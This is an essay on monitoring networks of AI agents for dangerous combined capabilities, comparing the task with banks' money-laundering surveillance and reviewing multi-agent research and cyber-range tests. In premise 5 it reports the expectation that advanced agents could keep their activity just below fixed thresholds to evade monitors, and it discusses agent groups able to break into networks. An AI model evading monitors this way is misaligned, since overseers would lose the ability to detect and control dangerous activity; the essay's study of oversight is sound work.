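# Monitoring networks of AI agents for dangerous combined capability: what anti-money-laundering surveillance teaches

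## AI agents that work together, and how banks watch for money laundering

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly plans, acts through tools and observes the results. Agents can give one another tasks, exchange messages and pay one another, and a group of them may be able to do a task that no member could do alone. If that task is dangerous, testing each agent separately would miss the danger. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed monitoring the links between agents to detect groups whose combined ability is becoming dangerous.

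For decades, banks have searched payment records for money laundering, in which groups of accounts together make the proceeds of crime look lawful. Monitoring AI agents is similar in that the searcher tries to find a hidden group within a very large, mostly innocent network by the pattern of its dealings. Banks have tried this at scale and under legal duty, so their record is the nearest thing to a test of the idea.

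### Agents, and what passes between them

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into three parts. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, does the planning. Software called the harness turns the model's text into actions and returns the results to the model. More software, called the scaffold, supplies particular tools, such as a memory or access to outside services. The Gradient Institute, the Australian research institute where Reid and colleagues work, explains in *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents* that a chatbot answers and waits, while an agent checks what its action achieved and tries something else if it failed. Many copies of one design can run at once, and Reid and colleagues count each copy as a separate agent because each has its own context.

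Tomašev and colleagues illustrate delegation with four agents that together produce a report on a company's finances. The version here adds a fifth, a Seller that belongs to another company. A Planner receives the request from a human. It asks a Searcher to find market news and company filings, a Reader to extract the revenue and profit figures from the filings, and an Analyst to write and run code that works out the trend. The Planner then writes the summary. Some of the filings cost money, so the Searcher buys them from the Seller.

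The Searcher and the Seller were built by different firms and have not interacted before, so they need a common format, such as Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that Google introduced in 2025. The Agentic AI Foundation describes A2A using four objects: agent cards, tasks, messages and artifacts. The Seller publishes an agent card, a small file that lists what the agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. The Searcher opens a task, which has an ID number, a state and a history. The two agents exchange messages about the task, and the Seller returns the filing as an artifact, the A2A term for a task's output. In A2A terms, the Searcher is the client and the Seller is the remote agent.

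*402 Payment Required*, by Marco Gonzalez and Prakash Rao Bethapudi of the Agentic AI Foundation, describes how agents can pay over the ordinary web using a protocol called x402. The Searcher requests the filing, and the Seller's server replies with its terms and code 402, the web's code for "payment required". The Searcher sends back a signed authorisation, and the server confirms that the payment has settled. No human needs to be involved. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase contributed the protocol to the new x402 Foundation, and the Linux Foundation (2026) announced the new body's operational launch on July 14. Card companies are building their own payment systems for agents. Mastercard launched a service in June 2026 that lets agents complete transactions among themselves, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026). An earlier Mastercard product, which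 reached Australia in January, lets a cardholder authorise an agent to shop. Reid and colleagues point out that the merchant and the banks on both sides can then recognise that an agent, not the cardholder, made the purchase.

How much of this happens today is less clear. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few connected their agents on purpose. The exception was coding, where commercial agents already start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Other agents interacted by accident, through a shared document or calendar. Reid and colleagues also describe the AI Village, a long-running experiment by the organisation Sage. Its agents set up a public page so that outside agents could find and contact them, although nobody had supplied a platform for this.

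An interaction graph maps such dealings. Its nodes are the agents, and its edges are the messages, delegated tasks, payments or shared resources that link them. The whole graph for the financial report fits in a small table.

| From | To | Kind of link | What passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Searcher | delegated task | "find news and filings" |
| Planner | Reader | delegated task | "extract revenue and profit" |
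| Planner | Analyst | delegated task | "work out the trend" |
| Searcher | Seller | payment | a fee for two filings |
| Searcher | Reader | shared resource | filings in a common folder |
| Reader | Analyst | message | a table of figures |

Even this toy graph contains a cluster, a set of agents more closely linked to each other than to the rest. The Planner, Searcher, Reader and Analyst form the cluster because five of the six possible pairs among them are linked, while the Seller is linked to only one of the four. In the fifth row, the Searcher never messages the Reader but leaves files in a folder for the Reader to pick up. A monitor that logged only messages would miss that link.

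A graph of agents can record more than who contacts whom. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of graph methods for agent systems, describes graphs whose nodes include skills, tools and computing resources as well as agents. The edges record which capabilities each agent has, which resources it may use, and how reliable it has proved. Engineers want such graphs so that, for example, if the Analyst loses access to its computer, the system can find a compatible replacement and reassign the work. Much the same information would help a safety monitor, because a record of contacts alone shows that the Reader and the Analyst talked, but not what either of them can do.

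### Who proposed watching the graph, and why

The proposal that Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in December 2025 starts from a gap in current practice. Developers train and test models one at a time, which makes sense for a single model because its developer can measure its abilities before release. A group of agents has no release before which it could be tested, because it forms when agents with different owners start to trade and delegate. They argue that human-level general intelligence might first appear this way, in a group of specialist agents, and go unrecognised at first. The change could also be abrupt. In the example above, a better Planner might overnight get far more out of the same Searcher, Reader and Analyst.

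They propose a market for agents with four layers of defence: market rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside law. In the monitoring layer, software would continuously track transactions, dependencies and flows of information across the graph, and look for parts of it that are forming what they call an "intelligence core". They concede that the methods for finding such parts come from the study of human social networks and need extending, because agents, unlike people, can copy themselves, vanish and restart, or create assistants to act in their place.

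Much of the rest of the design resembles bank compliance, a comparison the paper partly makes itself. Every agent would need a registered identity tied to the verified legal identity of its owner before entering the market. A tamper-proof ledger would record its transactions. The paper also proposes searching the transaction network for circular deals and for price-fixing among supposedly independent agents, and keeping the exact triggers secret from participants, as in financial audits.

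All of this assumes a market where someone controls entry. Reid and colleagues consider what remains possible without that control in a report for the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. In August 2026 it became the first publication of the Australian AI Safety Institute, according to the Gradient Institute. They distinguish three settings. In the first and simplest, one organisation runs every agent. In the second, several organisations share a platform and its rules, and the platform's operator sits between the participants and can monitor the interaction graph. The third is the open internet, which has no such operator. Reid and colleagues cite graph analysis as a potential response to dangerous collective abilities, but they add that the infrastructure to apply it in open environments does not exist, and they call detection at the scale of a whole population "an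 open coordination problem". Part of the difficulty is technical, because methods that work from partial views are at an early stage. The rest is institutional, because nobody is responsible for the monitoring.

### One payment's path through a bank

National laws require banks to watch for money laundering by checking their customers, monitoring transactions and reporting suspicions. These laws follow the standards of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body. The following hypothetical payment shows how these duties fit together.

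Suppose a student opens a bank account. The bank verifies her identity, asks where her money will come from, and records that she expects about £800 a month from a part-time job. It can then compare her later behaviour with this record. *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (2026), a paper on AI in financial surveillance, lists ongoing customer checks among a bank's duties, alongside transaction monitoring.

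Three weeks later, fourteen strangers pay a total of £9,400 into the account within two days, and the student sends £9,200 to an account abroad. The bank's software checks each transaction against a set of monitoring rules. One rule covers accounts less than 90 days old that pass on more than nine-tenths of their incoming money within 48 hours. The payment abroad meets these conditions, so the software raises an alert, which flags the case for review. None of the fifteen transactions looks remarkable on its own. The paper notes more generally that a transaction can become suspicious only when viewed alongside many others. Such a rule encodes a typology, a known pattern of laundering, in this case many accounts paying into one.

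An investigator at the bank opens the alert. The student may have an innocent explanation, for example that she is organising a group holiday, the fourteen strangers are her classmates and the foreign account belongs to a hotel. *Project Hertha*, an experiment with payment data by the Bank of England and the BIS Innovation Hub, the research arm of the central banks' own bank, notes that banks may ask the customer for more information. The investigator closes the case if her answer holds up, and otherwise writes a suspicious activity report, which a bank must send to the authorities when it suspects crime. In the traditional process, described in *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025), the investigator compiles the transactions, the customer's details and a written account of the grounds for suspicion in a format that the regulator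 prescribes. The bank does not have to prove anything, and in most countries the law forbids it to tell the student about the report.

The report goes to the financial intelligence unit, a national agency that receives such reports from every bank in the country. In the United States this is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the Treasury. The unit can make connections that no single bank could. For example, it might see that two other banks have reported customers who paid the same foreign account in the same week. It can pass its findings to the police, who decide whether to investigate and can obtain further records and ask a court to freeze the money. Before the police are involved, private employees do most of the work and nobody has the power to arrest anyone.

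Textbooks divide laundering into three stages, and the student's payment belongs to the second. Placement brings the proceeds of crime into the financial system, for instance when a drug dealer puts cash in a restaurant's till. Layering passes the money through many intermediaries so that its origin is hard to trace. Integration returns the money to its owner in a form that looks like ordinary wealth, such as a flat, a loan repayment or business profits. Not every scheme needs all three stages. The proceeds of an online fraud, for example, are already in a bank account, so placement takes almost no effort.

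Layering involves a network of accounts. The BIS Innovation Hub observes that criminals spread their accounts across several institutions to evade detection, while most prevention efforts look at one institution at a time. The student's bank can see her account, but not where the fourteen payers got their money or what happens to the £9,200 afterwards.

### Four ways to score a detector

Any system that raises alerts misses some true cases and flags some innocent ones, and four measures describe how often these mistakes happen. Suppose a bank has 100,000 accounts, 1,000 of which are used to launder money, and its software flags 2,480 accounts.

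| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laundering | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Innocent | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,480 | 97,520 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are true cases, meaning the kind the detector is meant to find (1,000 out of 100,000, or 1%). Recall is the share of true cases that the detector flags (500 out of 1,000, or 50%). Precision is the share of alerts that are true cases (500 out of 2,480, or about 20%). The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that the detector flags (1,980 out of 99,000, or 2%).

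The last two are easy to confuse, especially because bankers often use "false positive rate" to mean the share of alerts that are wrong. For this detector that share is about 80%, although the software flags only one innocent customer in fifty. Both figures count the same 1,980 mistakes, but the first is a share of all alerts and the second is a share of all innocent customers.

The four measures hang together in one formula:

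precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

With the numbers above, this gives 0.005 ÷ (0.005 + 0.0198), again about 20%. If recall and the false-alarm rate stay fixed, precision falls as true cases become rarer. An operator can also change the risk score at which accounts are flagged. According to the BIS Innovation Hub, flagging only the few accounts with the highest scores makes most alerts correct but misses more criminals than flagging many accounts would.

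The base rate depends on what one counts. In *Project Hertha*'s artificial payment data, which covered 1.8 million accounts and 308 million transactions, financial crime made up 1% of the accounts but only 0.04% of the transactions, proportions that the team expected to be realistic. The choice of unit matters even more for agents, because monitors are looking for groups. Five agents can form 26 groups of two or more, and thirty agents can form over a billion.

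### The argument in six premises

The argument that monitoring agent networks is feasible requires six premises about agents, data and institutions. They need not hold everywhere. A premise might hold inside a single company but not on the open internet.

1. Groups can hold dangerous capabilities that no member holds. The financial report is a harmless case of agents doing together what none could do alone. The premise requires harmful cases, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network, and it requires that the ability really come from the combination. If one strong member could do the job alone, testing that member would be enough.

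2. Such groups leave a recognisable pattern. Bank investigators know the common shapes of laundering and can write rules for them. A monitor of agents would likewise need dangerous groups to differ from harmless ones in who deals with whom, how often or in what order. Tomašev and colleagues suggest some warning signs, among them stable sub-networks with heavy traffic.

3. Someone can see enough of the network. In the example, the company that owns the Planner, Searcher, Reader and Analyst can record all six edges. The Seller's company can record one, and it cannot tell from that one what the filings are for.

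4. A monitor can tell true cases from innocent ones at a bearable cost. The cost includes the investigators' time and the harm to people whose legitimate agents come under suspicion or have to stop. How large it grows depends on the four measures above, and on how rare dangerous groups are.

5. The pattern survives attempts to avoid detection. Launderers split their deposits and add intermediaries once they learn what banks look for. The people who run agents could do the same, and so could the agents: Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced ones to keep their activity just below any fixed threshold.

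6. Someone has the duty and the power to act in time. Banking law settles who must look, who must report and who may seize the money. It can also tolerate some delay, because a bank usually files its report after the money has moved and the police can still pursue the owner. A monitor looking for dangerous capability would have to find the group, and someone would have to stop it, before the group put that capability to use.

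## What counts as a dangerous concentration of capability

Premise 1 is that a group of agents can have a dangerous capability that none of its members has. Testing this requires a way to count the capabilities that a group has but its members individually lack, and a way to tell which of those are dangerous.

### Three agents and six tasks

Fix a list of tasks, a budget, a deadline and a standard of reliability, for instance success in at least four attempts out of five. The collective capability of a group S, written C(S), is the set of tasks that S completes to that standard within the budget and the deadline. C(i) is the set that member i completes alone, with the whole group's budget and the same deadline. The capability surplus is the set of tasks in C(S) that appear in no member's own set:

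surplus(S) = C(S) − (C(1) ∪ C(2) ∪ … ∪ C(n))

The symbol ∪ merges sets, and the minus sign removes everything in the bracket. The formula gives a lone agent the whole group's budget because a test of that agent would reveal any task it can do with enough computing.

In a hypothetical trio of AI agents, the Mapper lists the computers that a company exposes to the internet, the Finder looks for flaws in software, and the Keeper can hold a long job on track for a week.

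| Task | Mapper alone | Finder alone | Keeper alone | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List a company's exposed computers | yes | no | no | yes |
| Find a flaw in a given program | no | yes | no | yes |
| Write a repair for the flaw | no | yes | no | yes |
| Keep a week-long job on track | no | no | yes | yes |
| Audit a whole network for its owner | no | no | no | yes |
| Break into a defended network | no | no | no | yes |

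The group can complete all six tasks, while its members working separately can complete only four between them, so the surplus is the audit and the break-in. Audits are a service companies pay for, so a surplus alone is no cause for alarm. The simplest danger condition uses a list H of harmful tasks and counts a group as dangerous if its surplus contains at least one task on H. If H includes the break-in, this trio is dangerous.

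Any such list will have gaps. Tomašev and colleagues suggest also tracking how quickly new collaborations between agents produce new abilities, because a group may become more capable gradually, without crossing an obvious threshold. If the trio could do four tasks last month and six this month, it has gained two tasks in a month, whether or not they are on the list.

If a fourth agent that only translates manuals joins the trio, the break-in is still in the surplus, so the foursome counts as dangerous, as does every larger group that contains the trio. A monitor should therefore look for the smallest dangerous group, the one that can no longer do the harmful task if any member leaves. If an upgrade lets the Finder break into networks alone, the break-in drops out of the surplus, although the trio is as dangerous as before. The surplus shows only whether a danger comes from combining agents,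 so a monitor still has to check each member's own abilities against H.

### What the surplus is not

The number of agents is a poor guide to whether a concentration of capability is dangerous. A thousand customer-service agents that answer a thousand customers have no surplus. Adding agents can also be wasteful. In the application-building teams of *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), each agent used the fewest tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) when there were about eight agents. Token use per agent rose in larger teams as the gains from each new agent shrank.

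Money and computing power are inputs to capability. An actor with a lot of either can make more attempts at a hard task or use a better model, which may be a good reason to watch large purchases of computing. But a rich owner with one agent doesn't have a group, and the definition doesn't count an ability as the group's if a single member could have had it with the same budget.

Whether agents are colluding depends on whom they cooperate against. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, reserve the word for settings such as markets, where society wants agents to compete and they cooperate instead. Sellers' agents that collude to keep prices high need no unusual skill, since each only has to avoid undercutting the others. Conversely, the trio above could work openly for a single owner, without colluding, and still be able to break into networks.

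Many agents can also do great harm by making the same mistake at once. Hammond and colleagues list such correlated failures under network effects, and put new group capabilities under a separate heading, "emergent agency". If ten thousand agents built on one model all misread the same news and sell the same shares, the damage comes from having so many similar agents. Each would have made the error alone, so a test of one agent could reveal it.

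### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any task that humans routinely do. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that it may first appear in a group of specialist agents, an idea they call the patchwork AGI hypothesis. Each agent would fall short of AGI, but the group's combined skills would cover the whole range of tasks. Eric Drexler, whom they cite as a forerunner, argued in 2019 that very advanced abilities were more likely to come from many limited AI services than from a single system.

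They start from the unevenness of individual models, which can reason at doctoral level about one question and make an embarrassing mistake on an easier one. Scaffolding widens these differences, because software that makes an agent good at, say, reading company filings tends to make it less useful for other tasks. The most capable model is also too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough, and a market of specialists develops. Shared protocols such as A2A then let these specialists find and hire one another. An orchestrator, an agent or program that splits up a job and sends each part to whichever agent does it best, lets the group finish the whole job.

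On this view, groups of agents should also be easier to run than groups of people, because agents exchange information very fast, may be copies of one model, and can all report to one coordinator without layers of management. The expense of connecting agents and fitting them into businesses could hold the patchwork back, since the network stays sparse while that expense remains high.

The hypothesis requires much more than premise 1 does. Tomašev and colleagues would identify a patchwork AGI by a surplus that spans many areas of thought, but three agents that together could break into networks and do little else would be dangerous without being close to general intelligence. Both the hypothesis and premise 1 assume that combining agents produces abilities the individual agents lack, and researchers have tested this assumption fairly often.

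### Do groups outperform single agents?

The largest controlled comparison of 2025 found that using a team of agents instead of a single agent produced gains and losses of about the same size. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran 260 configurations on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents that worked separately and pooled their output, agents under a coordinator, agents that debated as equals, and agents that combined coordination and debate. Each team had the same total number of reasoning rounds as the single agent, divided among its members.

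| Benchmark | Work | Team's score relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | an entry-level analyst's tasks | +57% to +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | finding information across websites | −35% to +9% |
| WorkBench | common office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing reported faults in real software | −15% to −2% |
| Terminal-Bench | system administration, security, machine learning | +2% working apart, −19% under a coordinator |
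| PlanCraft | crafting objects in the game Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

Records of individual runs explain the most extreme results. Making a wall in Minecraft takes a single agent three steps: look up the recipe, place the material, and craft. A coordinated team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and spent its budget on messages. An analyst's question, by contrast, splits into parts such as regulation, news and company filings, which several agents can research at once. On such questions, the average score rose from 0.349 to 0.631 with a coordinator.

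Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to lower the score on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Their statistical model accounts for only 37% of the variation in results, although it picked the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations they had held back. The tests on software faults and terminal work used just 20 tasks each.

Even the finance result does not prove a surplus, because an average does not show which tasks the teams finished. A rise from 35% to 63% may mean that teams finished tasks no single agent could, or that they more often finished tasks a single agent could sometimes finish.

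Several 2026 papers are more sceptical of teams. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue from a theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Let X be the right answer, Y the full set of documents and Z one agent's summary of them. An agent that reads only the summary cannot know more about the answer than an agent that reads everything. In their experiments on questions that require chaining several facts, single agents matched or beat teams that used the same number of reasoning tokens. The theorem assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of everything it reads. Real models do not, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up where long inputs degrade a single agent's work, or where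 someone pays for more computing.

*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports a similar outcome. With equal numbers of model calls, a team scored 0.015 higher than a single agent, a difference well within chance (p = 0.80). With two to three times the computing, the team only matched the single agent, at 0.739 each. *PACE* (2026) pools results from many studies. In 358 comparisons with a single answer from one model, teams scored 0.032 lower on average and did better 37% of the time. Compared with methods that sample several answers from one model, teams scored 0.051 lower and did better 24% of the time. One study supplied 180 of the 358 comparisons, and the 0.032 gap shrinks to 0.010 when every study counts equally. The pooled results therefore show no general advantage for teams, and at most a small disadvantage.

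But a pooled average can hide a surplus, which needs only one task that a team can do and its members cannot. Theory allows for such tasks. According to *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), which sums up the dispute, Tang and colleagues have proved that a team's relative gain grows with a task's depth (the number of steps) and width (the variety of abilities it requires). The 2026 paper's own model weighs the errors that accumulate as one agent's job gets longer against the losses that occur when agents hand work over. In that model, a single agent does better on short tasks, and a team should do better beyond some length.

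*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of a surplus. It compares teams of agents, which had no assigned roles and shared findings through a common folder, with the same number of agents working separately. The separate agents were scored by the best result any of them reached, which is close to the union in the formula above. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, a team of k agents did as well as 4k separate ones, and its advantage grew with k. Teams reliably solved a task that no single agent could solve. In a contest to compress a program that recognises handwritten digits, four communicating agents got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four separate agents and 2,461 for the human record.

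Separate agents could still do better than a team when computing was scarce or when the agents had no feedback on their progress. Overall success on the puzzles was also low, at 8% or less. But a shared breakthrough can get a team past a point where its members would each get stuck. This requires clear feedback, which hacking often provides because a login either works or fails.

The experiment closest to a harmful task was a search for software flaws, one of several tests of agent groups that Anthropic published in August 2026. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* ("Your AIs may be ganging up to deceive you"; 冷眸, 2026) describes the tests in detail. Forty-five agents, each with its own virtual machine, searched 15 open-source projects and compared notes on a forum, while a separate agent judged whether each flaw was real and new. They found 266 flaws using about 27 million tokens, while agents working without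 coordination found 21 using 6.5 million. Part of the gap arose because about half of the group's finds lay in parts of the code that the uncoordinated agents had not been instructed to search. Within the same core directories, both methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. But only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the group, which chose its own targets and developed its own specialists, was mostly finding flaws that the uncoordinated agents missed.

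All these teams had one owner and one goal. Patchwork AGI would need agents with different owners to cooperate, which they currently do badly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) observes that agents work together efficiently when one treats another as a tool, with a clear request and answer, but struggle when they must deal with each other as lasting peers. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) used four simulated settings, including a shared computing budget and a group food order. In all four, results were worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. Some teams stalled as they grew. Naming a leader and stating priorities helped where agents shared a budget. For now, capable groups are therefore more likely to form inside one organisation, which can test them as a whole, than on the open internet,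 where nobody can.

### Hard cases

In 2026 large teams of agents produced some of the longest computer-checked proofs in existence. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes two such projects at Anthropic. In September a researcher and dozens of agents wrote out a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This took 11 days and about 6 billion tokens. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. A platform that mapped the unproved pieces fixed this. In November one lead agent and 999 helpers reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, without that platform or a researcher's direction. They claimed tasks and left notes in a shared database, and they started with 47 results already proved in September.

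Whether this team had a surplus depends on the deadline. A thousand agents working for 28.7 hours is 28,700 agent-hours, or more than three years for one agent working without a break. Only the group could finish within a week, but with no deadline, a single agent that stayed on task might finish too. A deadline is usually realistic for harmful tasks, because defenders repair flaws and change passwords.

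The team's surplus is in theorem-proving, which is not on H, so the list condition does not flag the team. The growth condition would, since the team finished the work about nine times as fast as its predecessor had two months earlier. That seems acceptable if the flag leads to a test of what else the team can do, but wasteful if it leads to a shutdown. The agents had no internet access, and software checked each command before it ran, so they could do little harm during the experiment, whatever their skills.

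The formalization of the classification of finite simple groups raises the question of whether S should include people. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days to formalize a proof that originally filled some 15,000 pages. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, names 31 contributors, eight of them for mathematics, and includes the plan that the agents received at the start. Without those people, S may no longer be able to do the task. Tomašev and colleagues would still call a group with human members patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if its agents set the goals and hired people only for narrow or physical jobs. At Axiom, the people set the goals. This difference matters little for finding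 danger. If agents pay a chemist for one step of a synthesis, they can complete the synthesis, so S should include the chemist.

Suppose a network has one strong agent and fifty weak helpers. If the strong agent can do the harmful task alone, the helpers add nothing to the surplus, and the monitor's concern is that agent. If it fails alone because the job is too large to finish in time, the helpers do create a surplus, and any fifty may be enough. Stopping a few helpers would achieve little because the owner could replace them within minutes, but the strong agent would be much harder to replace.

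Some groups could do harm but never try. A security company, for example, may run agents that break into clients' networks, at the clients' request, to find weak points. C(S) covers what a group would complete if set to the task, so this group meets the definition as fully as a criminal one does. The comparison with banks is weakest here, because a bank looks for things customers have done, and a payment leaves a record, while an unused ability may leave none. Reid and colleagues describe a narrower concern, collective capabilities that no member has and "no principal sanctioned", where a principal is whoever the agent acts for. Used as a test of danger, their wording would exempt the security company, but it would also exempt a criminal who assembled the agents on purpose. Consent therefore has to come from someone other than the owner, such as the client whose network is being tested or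 a licensing body.

### When one model can do it alone

The main objection to premise 1 is that single models now do what people feared groups would do. Breaking into a well-defended network is the standard example of a task that should take a team of specialists. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. In April 2026, a model became the first to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December, two OpenAI models had beaten AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, in every completed run without human help, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its builders didn't plant a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports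 that the newer model succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

AISI ran the test with the models' safeguards off and no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. These limits don't restore the case for focusing on groups, because a single model carried out the break-in. In the terms used above, the break-in has moved from the surplus into a single member's set, as it did when the Finder got its upgrade. The ceiling that Kim and colleagues found suggests that this happens regularly, because a team's advantage on a given task shrinks and then reverses as single models improve. This also weakens the case for patchwork AGI, which rests partly on single models remaining uneven in their abilities. On this view, governments should test and guard the few strongest models, and mapping which agents communicate would distract them from doing so.

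Anyone assessing whether a network of agents is dangerous should begin with its strongest member. A monitor that recorded only the links between agents would miss a lone agent that could break into a company by itself.

Surpluses move to harder tasks, and the objection does not show that they disappear. The digit-recognition contest that Park and colleagues ran used GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong model by the standards of 2026, and four communicating copies still did much better than separate copies could. The thousand-agent proof came from an even stronger model. If teams can do more than whatever model they consist of, there will always be tasks just beyond the best single model that a team can do, and some of them will be harmful.

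A second reason is that a customer who is denied a provider's strongest model, or allowed to use it only with safeguards on, can still connect weaker models, including ones that anyone may download. Testing each model separately would not show what the combination can do. It is uncertain how well this works for attacks on networks, and the team results on Kim and colleagues' security and administration tasks are not encouraging for the attacker. AISI's range could test this directly. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy in every attempt, so if a team of GPT-5.6 Sol agents succeeded there with no more computing than the single agent had, that would demonstrate a dangerous surplus. Repeated failure by well-organised teams would suggest that, for this kind of harm, the danger comes from individual models.

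## How graph analysis finds laundering networks, and how well it does in tests

AISI can test a team of agents on a cyber range only after someone notices that the team exists. Banks have the same problem with launderers, because an investigator can question a customer only after something singles out their account from millions of others. Researchers have developed several ways to search a payment graph for hidden groups and have tried them on real Bitcoin payments and simulated banks. The results help test premise 2, that such groups leave a recognisable pattern, and premise 4, that a monitor can tell them from innocent groups at a bearable cost.

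### Shapes in a small payment network

Suppose a network has ten accounts. A launderer controls accounts A to E. A pays B, C and D, and these three pass nearly all of the money to E within two days. The other five accounts are innocent. F is a bakery that pays its employees, G, H and I, who all shop at the same supermarket, J. G also buys a used bicycle from B, and that payment is the only link between the two halves. The network has thirteen links in total.

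Many typologies correspond to a shape in such a graph. *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (Altman, Blanuša and colleagues, 2023) defines eight such typologies, taken from an earlier simulator called AMLSim. In each, the launderer controls every account. The last column of the table below adds an innocent arrangement with the same shape.

| Shape | What happens | Innocent example |
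|---|---|---|
| Fan-out | one account pays several others | an employer pays wages |
| Fan-in | several accounts pay one | customers pay a shop |
| Gather-scatter | several accounts pay one, which then pays several others | a club treasurer collects fees and pays suppliers |
| Scatter-gather | one account pays several, which all pay the same further account | the staff of one firm use one supermarket |
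| Cycle | money passes through other accounts and returns to the first | businesses in a small town buy from one another |
| Random | money moves along a chain and does not return | a tenant pays a landlord, who pays a builder |
| Bipartite | a set of senders pays a set of receivers | households pay the same few utilities |
| Stack | a bipartite pattern with a further layer of receivers | shops pay wholesalers, which pay factories |

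A to E and F to J both form a scatter-gather. Ye, Laxman and colleagues (2026), in *Blazing AML*, make the same point about fan-in and fan-out, which are too common in lawful banking to be suspicious in themselves. A detector has to combine the shape with something else, such as the amounts or the timing.

### Searching for known shapes

A program can search for scatter-gathers directly, which is called pattern mining. Starting from each account, it lists the accounts that this one pays, then lists the accounts that those pay. It reports any account on the second list that at least three accounts on the first have paid. In the small network, it would report E when starting from A, and J when starting from F. If it also required the money to arrive within two days, it would exclude the bakery, because the bakery's staff spend their wages over the month.

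According to Ye and colleagues, launderers can use anywhere from a few to dozens of intermediaries, and the payments need not follow a strict order. A search for exact copies would need a separate template for every variant. Their system, BlazingAML, lets an analyst describe a shape as a series of stages, much like the search above, and turns the description into fast code. It counts how often each payment appears in each shape and passes the counts to a classifier, a program that learns from labelled cases to separate illicit payments from lawful ones. On ordinary processors, BlazingAML ran on average 210 times as fast as IBM's pattern-mining software, but it was no more accurate, because both programs produce the same counts.

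An investigator may prefer a score that she can check by hand. GARG-AML, which Deprez, Baesens and colleagues (2025), in *GARG-AML against Smurfing*, introduced, gives each account a number between −1 and 1 for how closely its surroundings resemble a scatter-gather or gather-scatter. Call the accounts that it deals with directly the middle accounts, and those two steps away the far accounts. In the version that ignores the direction of payments,

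score = (share of possible middle–far links that exist) − (share of possible links within the middle group or within the far group that exist)

The score is high when the middle accounts all deal with the same far accounts but not with each other. For A, the middle accounts are B, C and D, and the far accounts are E and G. Four of the six possible middle–far links exist, with none inside either group, so A scores 0.67. But before scoring, GARG-AML divides the network into communities and discards the payments between them. If this removes the bicycle sale, G is no longer two steps from A, all three of the remaining possible middle–far links exist, and A scores 1. The bakery then scores 1 as well.

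Deprez and colleagues planted laundering schemes in artificial networks of up to about 100,000 accounts. On average, 54% of the accounts that scored above 0.5 were illicit. Precision rose to about 90% when decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, used the scores as inputs. These averages overstate how well the method works, because in the smallest networks between 40% and 74% of all accounts were illicit. When the schemes ran through accounts that already had ordinary dealings in the network, precision fell to 4% for the score alone and to between 29% and 37% with trees. On simulated bank data, the 0.5 threshold flagged almost no accounts.

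### Dividing the network into communities

Community detection looks for clusters of accounts, whatever their shape. The most popular approach searches for the division of the network with the highest modularity:

Q = Σ [ l/L − (d/2L)² ]

The sum runs over the groups in the division. L is the number of links in the whole network, l is the number inside the group, and d is the group's total degree, the number of link ends attached to its members. The first term is the share of all links that lie inside the group. The second is the share expected there if links joined accounts at random.

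In the small network, each half has six internal links and one end of the bicycle sale, so d = 2 × 6 + 1 = 13 for each half. Splitting the network into these halves gives Q = 2 × [6/13 − (13/26)²] = 0.42, while putting all ten accounts in one group gives Q = 1 − 1 = 0. Maximising modularity therefore separates the launderer's accounts from the bakery's, but it doesn't show which half is criminal.

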